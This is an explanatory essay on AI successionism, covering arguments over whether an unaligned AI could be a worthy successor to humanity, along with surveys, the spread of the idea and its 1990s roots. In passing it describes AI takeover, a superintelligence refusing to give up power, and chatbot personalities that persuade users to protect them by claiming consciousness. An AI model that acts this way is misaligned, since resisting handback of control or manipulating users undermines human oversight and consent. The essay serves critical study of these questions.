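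Yudkowsky's argument is a reply to people who expect an alien successor to be strange but wonderful. Anything we find wonderful, however strange, appeals to something in us, and an AI with unrelated goals would have no reason to produce it. He thinks the future must inherit, in detail, the values by which we could recognise it as good, but it need not contain human bodies or customs.

The conclusion depends on how many traits a successor must have and whether those traits tend to occur together. A successor might need six essentials, such as consciousness, concern for others and a dislike of repetition. If an AI has an independent 88 per cent chance of having each one, its chance of having all six is 0.88⁶, or about 46 per cent, so even someone optimistic about each trait should worry about the whole set. But an AI that learned from human writing might acquire most of the six together or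 miss most of them together, in which case its chance of having all six could be closer to 88 per cent.

Yudkowsky's examples make a good case that consciousness and boredom are indispensable, but they don't show that everything we value is equally so. A future without humour, for example, might still be worth a great deal.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people often place a low value on such AIs because they picture the stereotypical machine that turns everything into paperclips. The essay bases this partly on a Twitter poll, which is poor evidence, but the complaint is reasonable. Today's language models learn from people and understand ordinary human concepts far better than people expected in 2009, so an AI is much less likely to misunderstand an instruction to make people happy. But as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI might understand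 perfectly well what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

Bostrom also described how a future could be rich and worthless even without a paperclip maximizer. Robin Hanson expected competition to strip copied minds of whatever didn't make them more productive. Bostrom thought this might eventually include consciousness, if an unconscious program could do the same job more cheaply. The economy would then have inventions far beyond ours and nobody to enjoy them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". We don't know whether consciousness adds costs or can be removed, and it might be necessary for the most difficult kinds of thinking. But economic success would not be evidence that anyone was benefiting.

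### Could an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that some unaligned AIs could be morally valuable. In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", he called an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI might still have excellent values. Readers objected that such an AI would be aligned in every way that mattered. The disagreement is mostly about words, but Christiano's definition is useful because it separates being good from being obedient.

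By Christiano's definition, an AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as a future with an aligned AI. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to align them, but added that further thought could move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

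Christiano argued from the golden rule that good successors exist. He would not want the people of Earth to mistreat the people of another star system, and he thought an unaligned AI might stand in a similar relation to us. He then imagined a very strange way of building such a successor. We would simulate a planet like Earth until it evolved a civilisation, and give its people control of the real world if they were kind. We would judge their kindness by whether they would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated. If every civilisation in the universe followed this policy, each would lose its own world and gain another, and all would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

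Christiano called the plan "completely insane", and nobody is likely to try it. It is meant to show that a worthwhile successor doesn't have to share our history or obey our orders. The simulated people are plausible successors because they came from a process much like the one that produced us. A company training a useful product would have much less reason to expect a worthwhile successor.

He was therefore sceptical of people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. They think of AIs as children, but he thought an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit was just as realistic. He also worried that companies would learn to make AIs seem sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo might be better than humans at appearing human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a monster. He warned that people who care about AI welfare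 could easily confuse a machine's moral status with its fitness to take over.

Christiano thought the right unaligned AI might be a plausible backup plan, but he strongly preferred an aligned one. With an aligned AI, people could study the question of succession for as long as they liked and still create a successor later, but they could not change their minds after handing over control. He does not seem to have rejected succession on principle, since he guessed that "which AIs are good successors?" was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

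### How expensive is waiting?

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gives the largest estimate of what we lose by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the total population would be 10²³. A century is about 3 billion seconds, so if people live for a century, we lose about 30 trillion possible lives for every second we delay settling these stars. Bostrom rounded this up to 100 trillion.

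Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. As with Faggella's worthy successor, a long delay gives up only a tiny fraction of a future that lasts for billions of years. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

Bostrom accepted that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people who are already alive. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that cured ageing could save most of them. But an unchosen successor would save people only if it happened to care about them, so these deaths are mainly a reason to work quickly on alignment.

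A simple example shows how the costs compare. All the numbers are invented:

- There is a 60 per cent chance that an AI we could build today would be conscious and, if it is, a 40 per cent chance that it has worthwhile aims. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent.
- A successor with both is worth 100. A successor that lacks either is worth 0.
- A future that humans continue to run is worth only 20, because we may well manage it badly.
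- Fifty years of research would give us a test that passes 90 per cent of good successors and 10 per cent of bad ones.
- There is a 3 per cent chance that some other disaster ends civilisation during those fifty years.

If humans wait and use the test, they have a 21.6 per cent chance of getting a good successor (0.24 × 0.9) and a 7.6 per cent chance of accepting a bad one by mistake (0.76 × 0.1). In the other 70.8 per cent, they keep control. The fifty-year delay hardly matters if the future lasts a billion years.

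| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now, permanently | 0.24 × 100 | 24 |
| Wait fifty years, then use the test | 0.97 × (0.216 × 100 + 0.708 × 20) | 34.7 |
| Hand over now, but use the test in fifty years and take back control if the AI fails | 0.216 × 100 + 0.708 × 20 | 35.8 |

Waiting is much better than a permanent handover, even though a human-run future is worth less than the original gamble.

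The first and third rows describe the same machine with the same chance of being good. The value falls from 35.8 to 24 only because nobody can reverse the decision.

The third row comes out slightly ahead of waiting because it assumes that the AI would prevent other disasters while in charge. A superintelligence that didn't want to give up power could probably keep it, so this option may never be available.

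The case for waiting also depends on learning something. If fifty years of research produced no useful test, people would face the same gamble at the end, and waiting would be worth 0.97 × 24, or 23.3, slightly less than the 24 from handing over at once. A successionist could fairly ask what the researchers expect to find, since nobody can yet test an AI for consciousness, which is one of Dan Faggella's conditions for a worthy successor. A reliable way to discover a machine's aims would still help, because it would rule out many of the bad candidates.

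The example may understate how bad a successor could be, because it counts bad successors as worth nothing. A successor that created vast numbers of suffering minds would be much worse than nothing. A reader of Christiano's essay also pointed out that an AI spreading through space could displace alien civilisations, which a nuclear war on Earth would not do.

### The wish to control everything

In his 2024 essay series, "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", Joe Carlsmith is largely sympathetic to the fear of unchosen successors, but he thinks the argument for it can have ugly consequences. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends until one killed and ate him. Treadwell's gentleness was admirable in some ways, but it did not make the bears gentle, and people who plan to welcome a superintelligence in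 the same spirit could make the same mistake.

Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's attitude "deep atheism", a mistrust of nature and intelligence that goes further than not believing in God. Someone with this attitude expects nothing to go well unless people with good values make it go well. The natural response is to seek control, and two plans for doing so would give somebody extraordinary power. Scott Alexander once hoped for a superintelligence that would act as a gardener over the entire universe and stop destructive competition. Yudkowsky has argued that someone may need to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.

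Carlsmith then applies the fragility of value to humans. If a small error in an AI's values could ruin the future, small differences between people's values might too, once each person had centuries to reflect and a superintelligence to carry out their wishes. Two neighbours who agree about nearly everything now could end up wanting very different universes. The telephone-number argument implies that each should fear the other almost as much as an AI, and would have a reason to seize control first.

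Humans probably share far more with each other than with an arbitrary machine, but this makes the argument a matter of degree, and nobody knows how much similarity is enough. Carlsmith finds a better answer in the ways people already live with others whose values they don't share, including tolerance, fair compromise and respect for boundaries. A person doesn't need her neighbour to share her values if he will leave her house alone. Carlsmith hopes people can extend some of these norms to AIs, though the norms protect us only if the AIs follow them too.

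### What can successionists reply?

Successionists can point out that humans might lock in bad values as easily as machines might. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would never have to fear a rebellion or an election, and perhaps would not die of old age. Alignment would make this worse, because a disobedient AI might refuse his orders. Some safety proposals also concentrate power. Goertzel (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence*, describes Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps restricting its development to a few government-approved researchers.

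This is a serious objection to careless alignment, and it weakens Christiano's argument that an aligned AI keeps our options open, because the options stay open for whoever controls the AI. But in the worked example, waiting is still better than a permanent handover unless a human-run future is worth less than about 4.4 out of 100. Someone that pessimistic about humans should also doubt that the same humans, working in a hurry, will build a machine with good values.

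A second reply is that humans may never agree on a successor, so waiting for agreement means refusing for ever. The risks of waiting do add up, and at 3 per cent every fifty years, the chance of a disaster reaches about 46 per cent after a thousand years. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting would stop being worthwhile if the test took more than about 650 years to arrive. That is a good reason to start the research now and set a date for reviewing the question, but it doesn't give the people who are ready first a right to decide for everyone else. Societies often settle important matters by voting when they can't agree.

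The third reply is that it may be wrong to keep capable minds subordinate while humans decide. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that it would be extremely difficult to protect humanity from unaligned AIs without mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. To make sure an AI is safe, for example, researchers may deceive it about whether it is being tested, confine it, rewrite its values or delete it, all of which we would consider terrible to do to a person.

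The example above leaves out any harm that waiting does to AIs, which should count if some of them have moral status. Fifty years of waiting would look much worse if millions of conscious machines spent them in captivity. But people could avoid most of this harm by not creating such machines until they understood them better. Any that already existed might have a claim to protection, honest treatment and perhaps a share in decisions. Moral status wouldn't entitle them to rule everyone else, just as it doesn't entitle any human to do so.

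## How common are successionist views, and why do they spread?

Successionists seem to be a small minority even among the people who build AI, but a search found no surveys on whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The evidence is one researcher's estimate and several writers' impressions, which suggest that more people are resigned to losing control than want to be replaced.

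### What surveys have asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) comes closest to measuring how common successionist views are. It asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which puts the number of respondents at 2,778, criticises the survey as biased towards alarm. Even an unbiased version would measure only what researchers expect, and someone who gives extinction a 50 per cent chance may be horrified or delighted by the prospect. A successionist who hopes for a deliberate handover might not count it as disempowerment, and so give a low number.

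Surveys of the public have the same limitation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. Some people apparently agreed with both, but neither answer shows whether respondents would mind being replaced by AI.

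Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers were most worried about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other 97 per cent may simply worry more about a more immediate problem, such as misinformation.

A useful survey would describe a future in which AIs run the world and humans have died out peacefully, and ask whether that would be good, acceptable or bad. It would ask separately about a future in which humans survive but have no control, and about how likely each future is. Rare opinions are hard to measure. If 1 per cent of respondents are successionists and another 3 per cent choose the same answer carelessly or as a joke, only a quarter of those who choose it hold the view.

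### Impressions from inside the industry

The only published estimate is Andrew Critch's. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive.

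Critch did not choose these colleagues at random or ask them all the same question. He has worked on AI risk for more than a decade, so people with strong views on extinction are probably more likely to share them with him. His broad definition of successionism also includes people with no interest in a machine successor. Still, if even thirty AI developers have told him that humanity should go extinct, the view is not just something its opponents imagine.

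In a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price called successionists "cheerful apocalyptics". According to the extracts on Slashdot, Price considers theirs "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. He asked Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, how common it was. Lanier said that the believers were few but held "stations of great influence", and that AI researchers often discussed such ideas over dinner. He had heard people at AI conferences complain that having children makes someone too committed to the human species.

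Lanier's two observations are compatible, because people can discuss an idea constantly at dinner without believing it. His claim about influence is harder to check because he doesn't name the believers. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, points out that Richard Sutton, the most distinguished of Price's examples, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

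Sigal Samuel writes in Vox that successionism is "not a fringe view". She attended a symposium on the subject, where she was bound to meet people who held it, and some of her evidence of wider support is weak. Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and Sam Altman told Guillaume Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but we can't tell from this whether either man would accept the end of humanity.

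Teslo came to nearly the opposite conclusion after three weeks in San Francisco. She had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but this view did not seem common to her. She was alarmed instead by how many people who want humanity to survive would hand its future to a benevolent AI. She cites Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

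Supporters of a handover count as successionists by the definition used here, because humans would lose all control. But they want people to live well, so they disagree with someone who is cheerful about extinction on whether humans should survive, the question most people care about most. The resigned lab employee Teslo met differs from both, because he expects humans to lose control but doesn't want them to.

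| Attitude | Best evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wants AI to replace humanity, or is happy for it to | Few people, according to Lanier in Slashdot and to Teslo | Weak: two people's impressions |
| Would accept extinction for the sake of another goal | 1 to 10 per cent of AI developers, according to Critch | Weak: many conversations, but no fixed question or random sample |
| Wants a benevolent AI to rule over living humans | "Alarmingly common" in San Francisco, according to Teslo | Weak: three weeks in one city |
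| Expects to lose control and regrets it | Not unusual in San Francisco, according to Teslo | Weak: one quoted conversation |
| Expects human extinction | 47.9 per cent in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | Stronger, but no evidence of approval |

Critch thinks that a small minority of successionists could be enough to bring about human extinction. His personal forecast is an 85 per cent chance that AI leads to extinction. He attributes about 35 percentage points of that to people losing control of an early system, and the other 50 to a slower process that he blames on successionism. In that process, some owners automate mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can sustain an economy without people. Those owners grow richer than competitors who still employ and serve humans, so their share of power rises even if they remain a small minority. If he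 is right about this process, successionists' wealth matters more than their number.

### Kulveit's explanation

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. When two beliefs lead to conflicting predictions, people feel the discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that relieves a discomfort many people share has a good chance of spreading.

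Kulveit lists five sources of discomfort about AI:

1. People who build AI know the argument that it could be disastrous, and they also want to be the heroes of their own stories.
2. AI may make human skills and achievements irrelevant, which is sad even if nobody dies.
3. Extinction is dreadful to think about.
4. People want to be on the winning side of history.
5. Technology has made life better for centuries, and warnings about AI clash with that experience.

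He expects the pressure to be greatest on people close to AI development, and to increase as human-level AI gets nearer.

An engineer who thinks her work has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity could resign, decide that the risk is lower, or tell herself that it is better for careful people like her to build AI than for someone else to do it. Kulveit accepts that such justifications are more common than successionism. But if she keeps her job and uses one of them, she may still feel sad about becoming obsolete. If she decides instead that AI is humanity's worthy heir, she can believe that her work is heroic, that it follows the course of history and that the future will be good. Successionism is an extreme solution, but it addresses all five discomforts at once.

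She wouldn't have to invent any of this, because Kulveit thinks that new ideologies mostly recombine old ideas. He sorts the available ones into four groups:

- **Humanity is not worth much.** This draws on misanthropy and on guilt about the environment. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, who sees radical environmentalists and transhumanists converging in a "revolt against humanity".
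- **The successor deserves the world.** This extends campaigns against racism and speciesism to machines, and includes Hans Moravec's comparison of machines with children.
- **Nobody can stop it.** Kulveit observes that genocidal ideologies have also claimed to know where history was going.
- **The strong should replace the weak.** Marc Andreessen's manifesto adapts a line by the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who also helped write the Fascist Manifesto, calling for technology to be a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

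The last group is the least convincing, because Andreessen borrows Marinetti's style but wants humans to stay in charge. Fascists also made claims of inevitability, and their record is a good reason to ask for evidence when others do, but the resemblance doesn't make a claim false.

Kulveit thinks that chatbots can now spread ideas too. Where nobody moderates them, the chatbot personalities that last are those that persuade people to look after them, for example by claiming to be conscious or offering a partnership between humans and AI. Companies counter this, often by telling their models to deny being conscious. He expects the result to be a soft version of successionism, with talk of "cosmic evolution" and the moral status of AIs but not of replacement. He says the overall effect is unclear, and he gives no count of how often chatbots talk like this or whether it changes anyone's mind.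 Believing that a chatbot has feelings is also very different from wanting AI to replace humanity.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) offers an earlier explanation. It describes "doomer accelerationism", the attitude of people who fear AI but can't think of anything to do except build it, and attributes it to a crisis in humanism, which bases the value of human beings on what they can do and decide. If machines will do everything better, people who value humans this way no longer know what humans are for. On this account, the problem is a bad theory of human worth, and a better theory might help more than relief from guilt.

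### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* was probably a small step backwards. In a comment on it, he agreed that people underrate the forces that spread ideas, but he called it "bad form" to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He wanted three separate pieces: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an account of why successionism spreads.

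Ngo also thought that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Believing that the world is in danger and that you are among the few who understand why makes your work feel extremely important. A very high estimate of doom can even be comforting, because if humanity is almost certain to lose, nobody can blame you for failing to save it. These explanations don't show that AI is safe, just as Kulveit's account doesn't show that successionism is wrong. Kulveit says he isn't trying to show that, although he believes successionism is "false and dangerous".

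Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of doom ideas, and had notes for an essay on the subject. He said that in his experience readers can't see the point of a general theory without a case study, but accepted that he could have used several examples. Another commenter defended the published essay, arguing that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous, and that it helps to know how someone comes to hold that view.

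This defence is reasonable only if Kulveit has identified the right cause. A third commenter suspected that most successionists never feel the sadness or fear that Kulveit thinks their views relieve. In this commenter's view, they assume that progress is good and don't seriously consider what could go wrong.

Some of the idea's history also doesn't fit Kulveit's explanation well. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible when he was 17, before he had built anything to feel guilty about. Derek Shiller made his case for replacement as a philosopher. Kulveit can answer that he is explaining why the view spreads, not who thought of it first, but then he needs evidence about the people who adopted it later.

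Individual cases are hard to interpret. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share many human concepts. He would therefore give them some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values. People can assess this argument on its merits, but Barnett also helped found a company that aims to automate all work, so Kulveit could say that the conclusion is convenient for him. Both the argument and its convenience may have influenced Barnett, and his essays don't show which mattered more.

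### How could someone test it?

Kulveit's account predicts that successionism will be most common among people who both build AI and expect it to displace humans, because they have the most discomfort to relieve. Suppose a survey produced these invented results:

| Share who would welcome replacement | Builds AI | Doesn't build AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to displace humans | 10% | 2% |
| Doesn't expect this | 3% | 2% |

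Building AI is associated with an 8-point rise among people who expect displacement, but only a 1-point rise among the others. Kulveit should expect this 7-point difference. If people became successionists mainly because they had read good arguments for successionism, most of the difference should disappear when researchers compare people who had read the same arguments. With figures like these, researchers would need about 250 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

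A single survey could not show whether working in AI leads people to successionism, because people who already like the idea of machine successors may choose to work in AI. Researchers could test this by surveying students before their first jobs and every year afterwards. If Kulveit is right, some would become successionists after joining an AI company, feel less distress afterwards, and be more likely to change their minds if they left. If most successionists held the view before they joined, or had never felt any distress, his explanation would be wrong for them.

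### What do opponents propose?

Kulveit wants people who reject succession to develop better ideologies of their own. He warns them not to rely on the claim that AI will never be very capable, which will become less credible as AI improves, or the claim that it could never have moral status, which he thinks is unsound. Samuel also wants a positive alternative, which she calls a new humanism. She argues in Vox that things are always valuable to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Her argument is close to Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity. It gives humans a good reason not to give up their future, but it doesn't settle how they should treat a conscious AI, which could say the same about itself.

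Samuel is dissatisfied with older kinds of humanism. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls for people "to remain profoundly human", and she takes the traditional position to be that technology should cure diseases but not enhance the species. She objects that humans have always changed, since even farming altered the shape of our jaws. She is right, but early farmers did not hand control of their lives to something else, so a new humanism needs a way to distinguish changes that leave people in charge from those that don't.

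Samuel turns to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, whose *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* argues that calling AI "superhuman" erases what matters most about being human. An interview with her, *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), considers why people crave stories about overcoming suffering and transcending what they are. It suggests addressing the causes of scarcity first, arguing that people with enough to live on will find their own ways to satisfy that craving. Reducing scarcity might make succession less attractive to someone who despairs of human life, but it seems less likely to affect well-paid AI researchers, whose basic needs are already secure.

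Other opponents appeal to consent. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Teslo asks what democracy would mean under an AI ruler, and when most of humanity would agree to have one. In an exchange on Haggstrom's blog, one writer would accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction for the benefits of superintelligence, and the other answers that ordinary people "should be asked for permission" first.

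The argument from consent doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or whose lives are better. A successionist could reply that nobody voted on electricity either. But people who disliked electricity could still vote on how to regulate it after it arrived, while people ruled by an AI would have no such power over it.

Politicians have begun to mention replacement, though they usually mean jobs. Vice President JD Vance assured people in his Paris speech that AI would not replace human beings. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* is sceptical of such language because it can calm people without changing policy. It notes that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke of "human flourishing" 17 times in one conversation. The ban that Yoshua Bengio suggested would do more than such language because a court could enforce it.

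Critch would like governments to require human involvement in industry, partly so that someone is accountable. He also wants social movements that help people enjoy being alive and take pleasure in each other's happiness. But he puts most of his effort into business. Industries such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment serve humans rather than machines, so their owners have a financial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive and well. He founded a healthcare company, which gives him a stake in this plan but also shows he takes it seriously.

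The plan works only while people can pay. If machines took most jobs and people had no other income, a hospital would lose its customers, and its owners could make more money by selling the building to a data centre company. Critch therefore wants these industries to secure a large share of the gains from AI within about five years, before the machine economy can function without them.

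## How much of the recent case repeats the 1990s?

Most of the recent case for AI successors appeared in print before 2000. Hans Moravec called the machines our children, argued that competition would put them in charge, and looked forward to their spreading through space. Nick Land described capitalism as an intelligence that would leave humans behind. Recent advocates also accuse people who disagree of a moral failing, and most have dropped Moravec's promise that humans would retire in comfort.

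The table compares the five arguments of the 1990s roboticists, and the theory of capitalism that Land developed in the CCRU, with five recent positions. "Same" means the recent advocate makes essentially the old argument. "Changed" means he keeps part of it but supports it differently or draws another conclusion. "Absent" means it plays no real part in his known case.

| 1990s argument | Page (as reported) | e/acc | Sutton | Faggella | Hanson |
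|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines are our offspring | Absent | Changed: they are "forks" of evolution | Same | Changed: they must also be worthy | Same |
| 2. Competition makes the handover unavoidable | Changed: the best minds will win | Changed: physics favours it | Same | Changed: a race produces bad successors | Same |
| 3. Intelligence matters, whatever carries it | Changed: it is speciesist to disagree | Same | Same | Changed: only if it is conscious | Changed: inheritance matters most |
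| 4. The cosmos needs minds that can leave Earth | Same | Same | Changed: AI is the next cosmic stage | Changed: AI may find new kinds of value | Absent |
| 5. Humans can retire in comfort | Absent | Changed: Andreessen promises jobs | Absent | Absent | Changed: people should buy insurance |
| CCRU: capitalism is a runaway intelligence | Absent | Changed: more cheerful, with physics added | Absent | Absent | Absent |

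Eight of the thirty cells are "same", thirteen "changed" and nine "absent". Other readers might mark some cells differently, but all eight "same" cells are in the first four rows. The claims about machines and the cosmos have survived much better than the promise to humans.

Richard Sutton is the closest to Moravec. In his early slides, Sutton expected "strong, multi-incremental economic incentives" to push people towards superhuman AI. Moravec made the same argument with his story of a family that keeps upgrading its robot, in which each step makes money without looking like a handover.

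Dan Faggella has changed the 1990s case the most. Moravec wrote in 1993 that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor", a consoling description of whatever came next. Faggella uses "worthy successor" for a standard that most AIs would fail.

How far e/acc has moved from Land depends on which supporters one reads. Palladium took the movement's aim to be "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines", which is close to what Land predicted. Marc Andreessen wants nearly the opposite in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he hopes Earth's population will grow to 50 billion or more, about six times what it is now, and then settle other planets.

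### Who influenced whom?

People can arrive at the same argument independently. Sutton's slides list milestones that come faster and faster, from life (3.7 billion years ago) to humans (1 million), farming (10,000) and computers (70). Land's "Meltdown" also lists dates that get closer together. But nothing suggests that Sutton took the idea from Land, and anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones will produce a list like this. To show influence, we need more specific evidence, such as a credit or a quotation.

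Sutton credits Moravec and very probably quotes him. Two consecutive slides of Sutton's, which may show the same chart twice, are labeled "figure by Hans Moravec, 1998" and note that computer power per $1,000 doubles every 18 months. Moravec published several charts of computing power around then. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*, rated animals and machines by the size of the computer needed to mimic them. At the rate on Sutton's slide, the hardware that Moravec thought would match a brain would have become affordable around 2024. Sutton gave human-level AI only an even chance by 2040, so he seems to have borrowed the chart without assuming that fast hardware would be enough.

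Sutton probably quoted Moravec in his 2023 talk. He said that AI "could displace us from existence", a phrase that also appears in Moravec's *Robot*, published more than twenty years earlier. In the passage after that phrase, which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* reproduces, Moravec says he is not as alarmed as many because he considers the machines "our progeny".

Robin Hanson knew Moravec's work in the 1990s and argued with him about it, but their published exchange of March 1998 was about computing power, not succession. The influence went both ways. Moravec described a small model he built as "loosely inspired" by Hanson's economic work. In it, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers achieve human-level AI in year 20. If their funders sacked seven-eighths of them and spent the savings on faster machines, the hardware would be ready in year 17, but the remaining 125 researchers would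 still have to make all the same discoveries. Hanson replied that the model ignored how many experiments the work would take. He added that if hiring more researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop work at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

In November 1999 Hanson joined an online discussion of *Robot*. Hal Finney had found a page of mathematics by Moravec showing how growth could run away to a "true Singularity" if knowledge kept growing in proportion to computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns to prevent this. So the idea of a runaway process was not unique to Warwick, although Moravec's version was about knowledge and computers and did not treat capitalism as an intelligence.

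The best evidence that Moravec influenced Hanson on succession itself comes from May 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky had pointed readers of a mailing list to an essay by Moravec, and Hanson wrote that he "especially liked" the section where Moravec argued that even immortals would have to change "in directions not of your own choosing", because their competitors and predators would keep improving. Hanson now says much the same to people who hope their descendants will stay recognisable.

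People who came to oppose a successor humanity hadn't chosen were reading Moravec too. In March 1998, Nick Bostrom announced the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* to a mailing list and included the abstract of Moravec's paper on computing power (*ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom 1998). He and Yudkowsky later wrote some of the most influential arguments against letting machines take over by default. We can therefore infer little from an interest in Moravec about which side someone will take.

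Andreessen also cites Land explicitly. He writes that technology and markets together make what Land "has termed the techno-capital machine", and he claims that this machine works for us. A critic quoted by Observational Epidemiology (2023) replies that this "gets Land exactly backwards", because Land thought techno-capital controlled us. Crooked Timber's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) treats Andreessen's praise as an endorsement of Land's philosophy, in which capitalism and humanity are incompatible and Land chooses capitalism. The first critic is more accurate, because Andreessen took a term and an image of endless acceleration from Land but rejects Land's conclusion throughout the manifesto.

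Andreessen may owe more to the magazine *Wired* than to Warwick. Karpf writes in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* that Louis Rossetto, one of the magazine's founders, "used to say exactly the same thing" in its early days. Rossetto told readers that the media and the government were trying to scare them away from a technology that would set them free, in his case the internet. Andreessen names him as one of his "patron saints". *Wired* also published Charles Platt's long profile of Moravec in 1995, so its readers could find Rossetto's optimism and Moravec's machine successors in the same magazine.

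d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, reports that after a guest on Tucker Carlson's show called Land "huge in Silicon Valley", Land told the magazine *Compact* that Silicon Valley had influenced him, not the reverse. Evans (2025) partly supports this, describing the CCRU's accelerationism as a nihilist version of Californian transhumanism that e/acc later brought to influential people in Silicon Valley. But Land can't be entirely right, because e/acc's founders credited him in a footnote. Ideas may have travelled from California to Warwick and back, with the CCRU dropping Moravec's reassurances and e/acc restoring some of the optimism.

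The evidence that Larry Page took his views from 1990s thinkers is only circumstantial. According to *The New York Review of Books*, he recruited Ray Kurzweil to Google in 2012, three years before the argument with Elon Musk, and Kurzweil became a director of engineering there. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with superintelligent machines, which is closer to what Page said in the *New York Times* account of the party than to what Max Tegmark remembered. But Page might have hired Kurzweil because he already agreed with him. Nobody has shown that Page took his views from Kurzweil, or that he read Moravec or Land. Faggella's use of "worthy successor" may also be a coincidence, since it is a natural phrase for the idea.

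### What is new?

The charge of speciesism is the most important addition to the 1990s case. Moravec could have used the word, which had been well known since 1975, but he mostly defended the machines by calling them family. Land came closer when he called resistance to technology "phobic", though he was accusing people of fear, not injustice. After Page called Musk a speciesist, people who preferred humans had to show that their preference was not a prejudice.

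The charge also affects what people may do to machines. Moravec thought that machine minds could be as valuable as ours, yet had few qualms about keeping them in bondage. Sutton argues that forcing AIs to work for us would be wrong and would eventually fail, and he complains in his slides that "many here are trying to make slavery work". The value of machine minds was once mainly a reason not to mourn if they replaced us, but it is now also a reason not to control them.

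Sutton presumably meant people working on AI safety when he wrote "many here", since the slides are on the Future of Life Institute's website. Moravec's ideas appalled his best-known critics in the 1990s, such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Roger Penrose, but these critics were not trying to make superintelligence safe. Successionists now face an organised field with its own plan for superintelligence, so they spend much of their time arguing against alignment and regulation. Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" as parts of a "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He also says that delaying an AI that would have prevented someone's death is "a form of murder". Lives lost to delay matter, but he does not count the people a badly made AI might kill.

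E/acc's appeal to thermodynamics is also new, and it reverses an earlier argument about entropy. In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, the critic Adam Kirsch describes Kurzweil's view that intelligence turns matter into information and so rescues it from entropy. E/acc's founders say the universe favours intelligence because it produces *more* entropy. Both can be true as physics, since a refrigerator lowers the entropy inside it by raising the entropy of the kitchen. But the two arguments reach the same conclusion even though one treats entropy as something to overcome and the other as something to increase, which suggests that the physics is not what persuades people.

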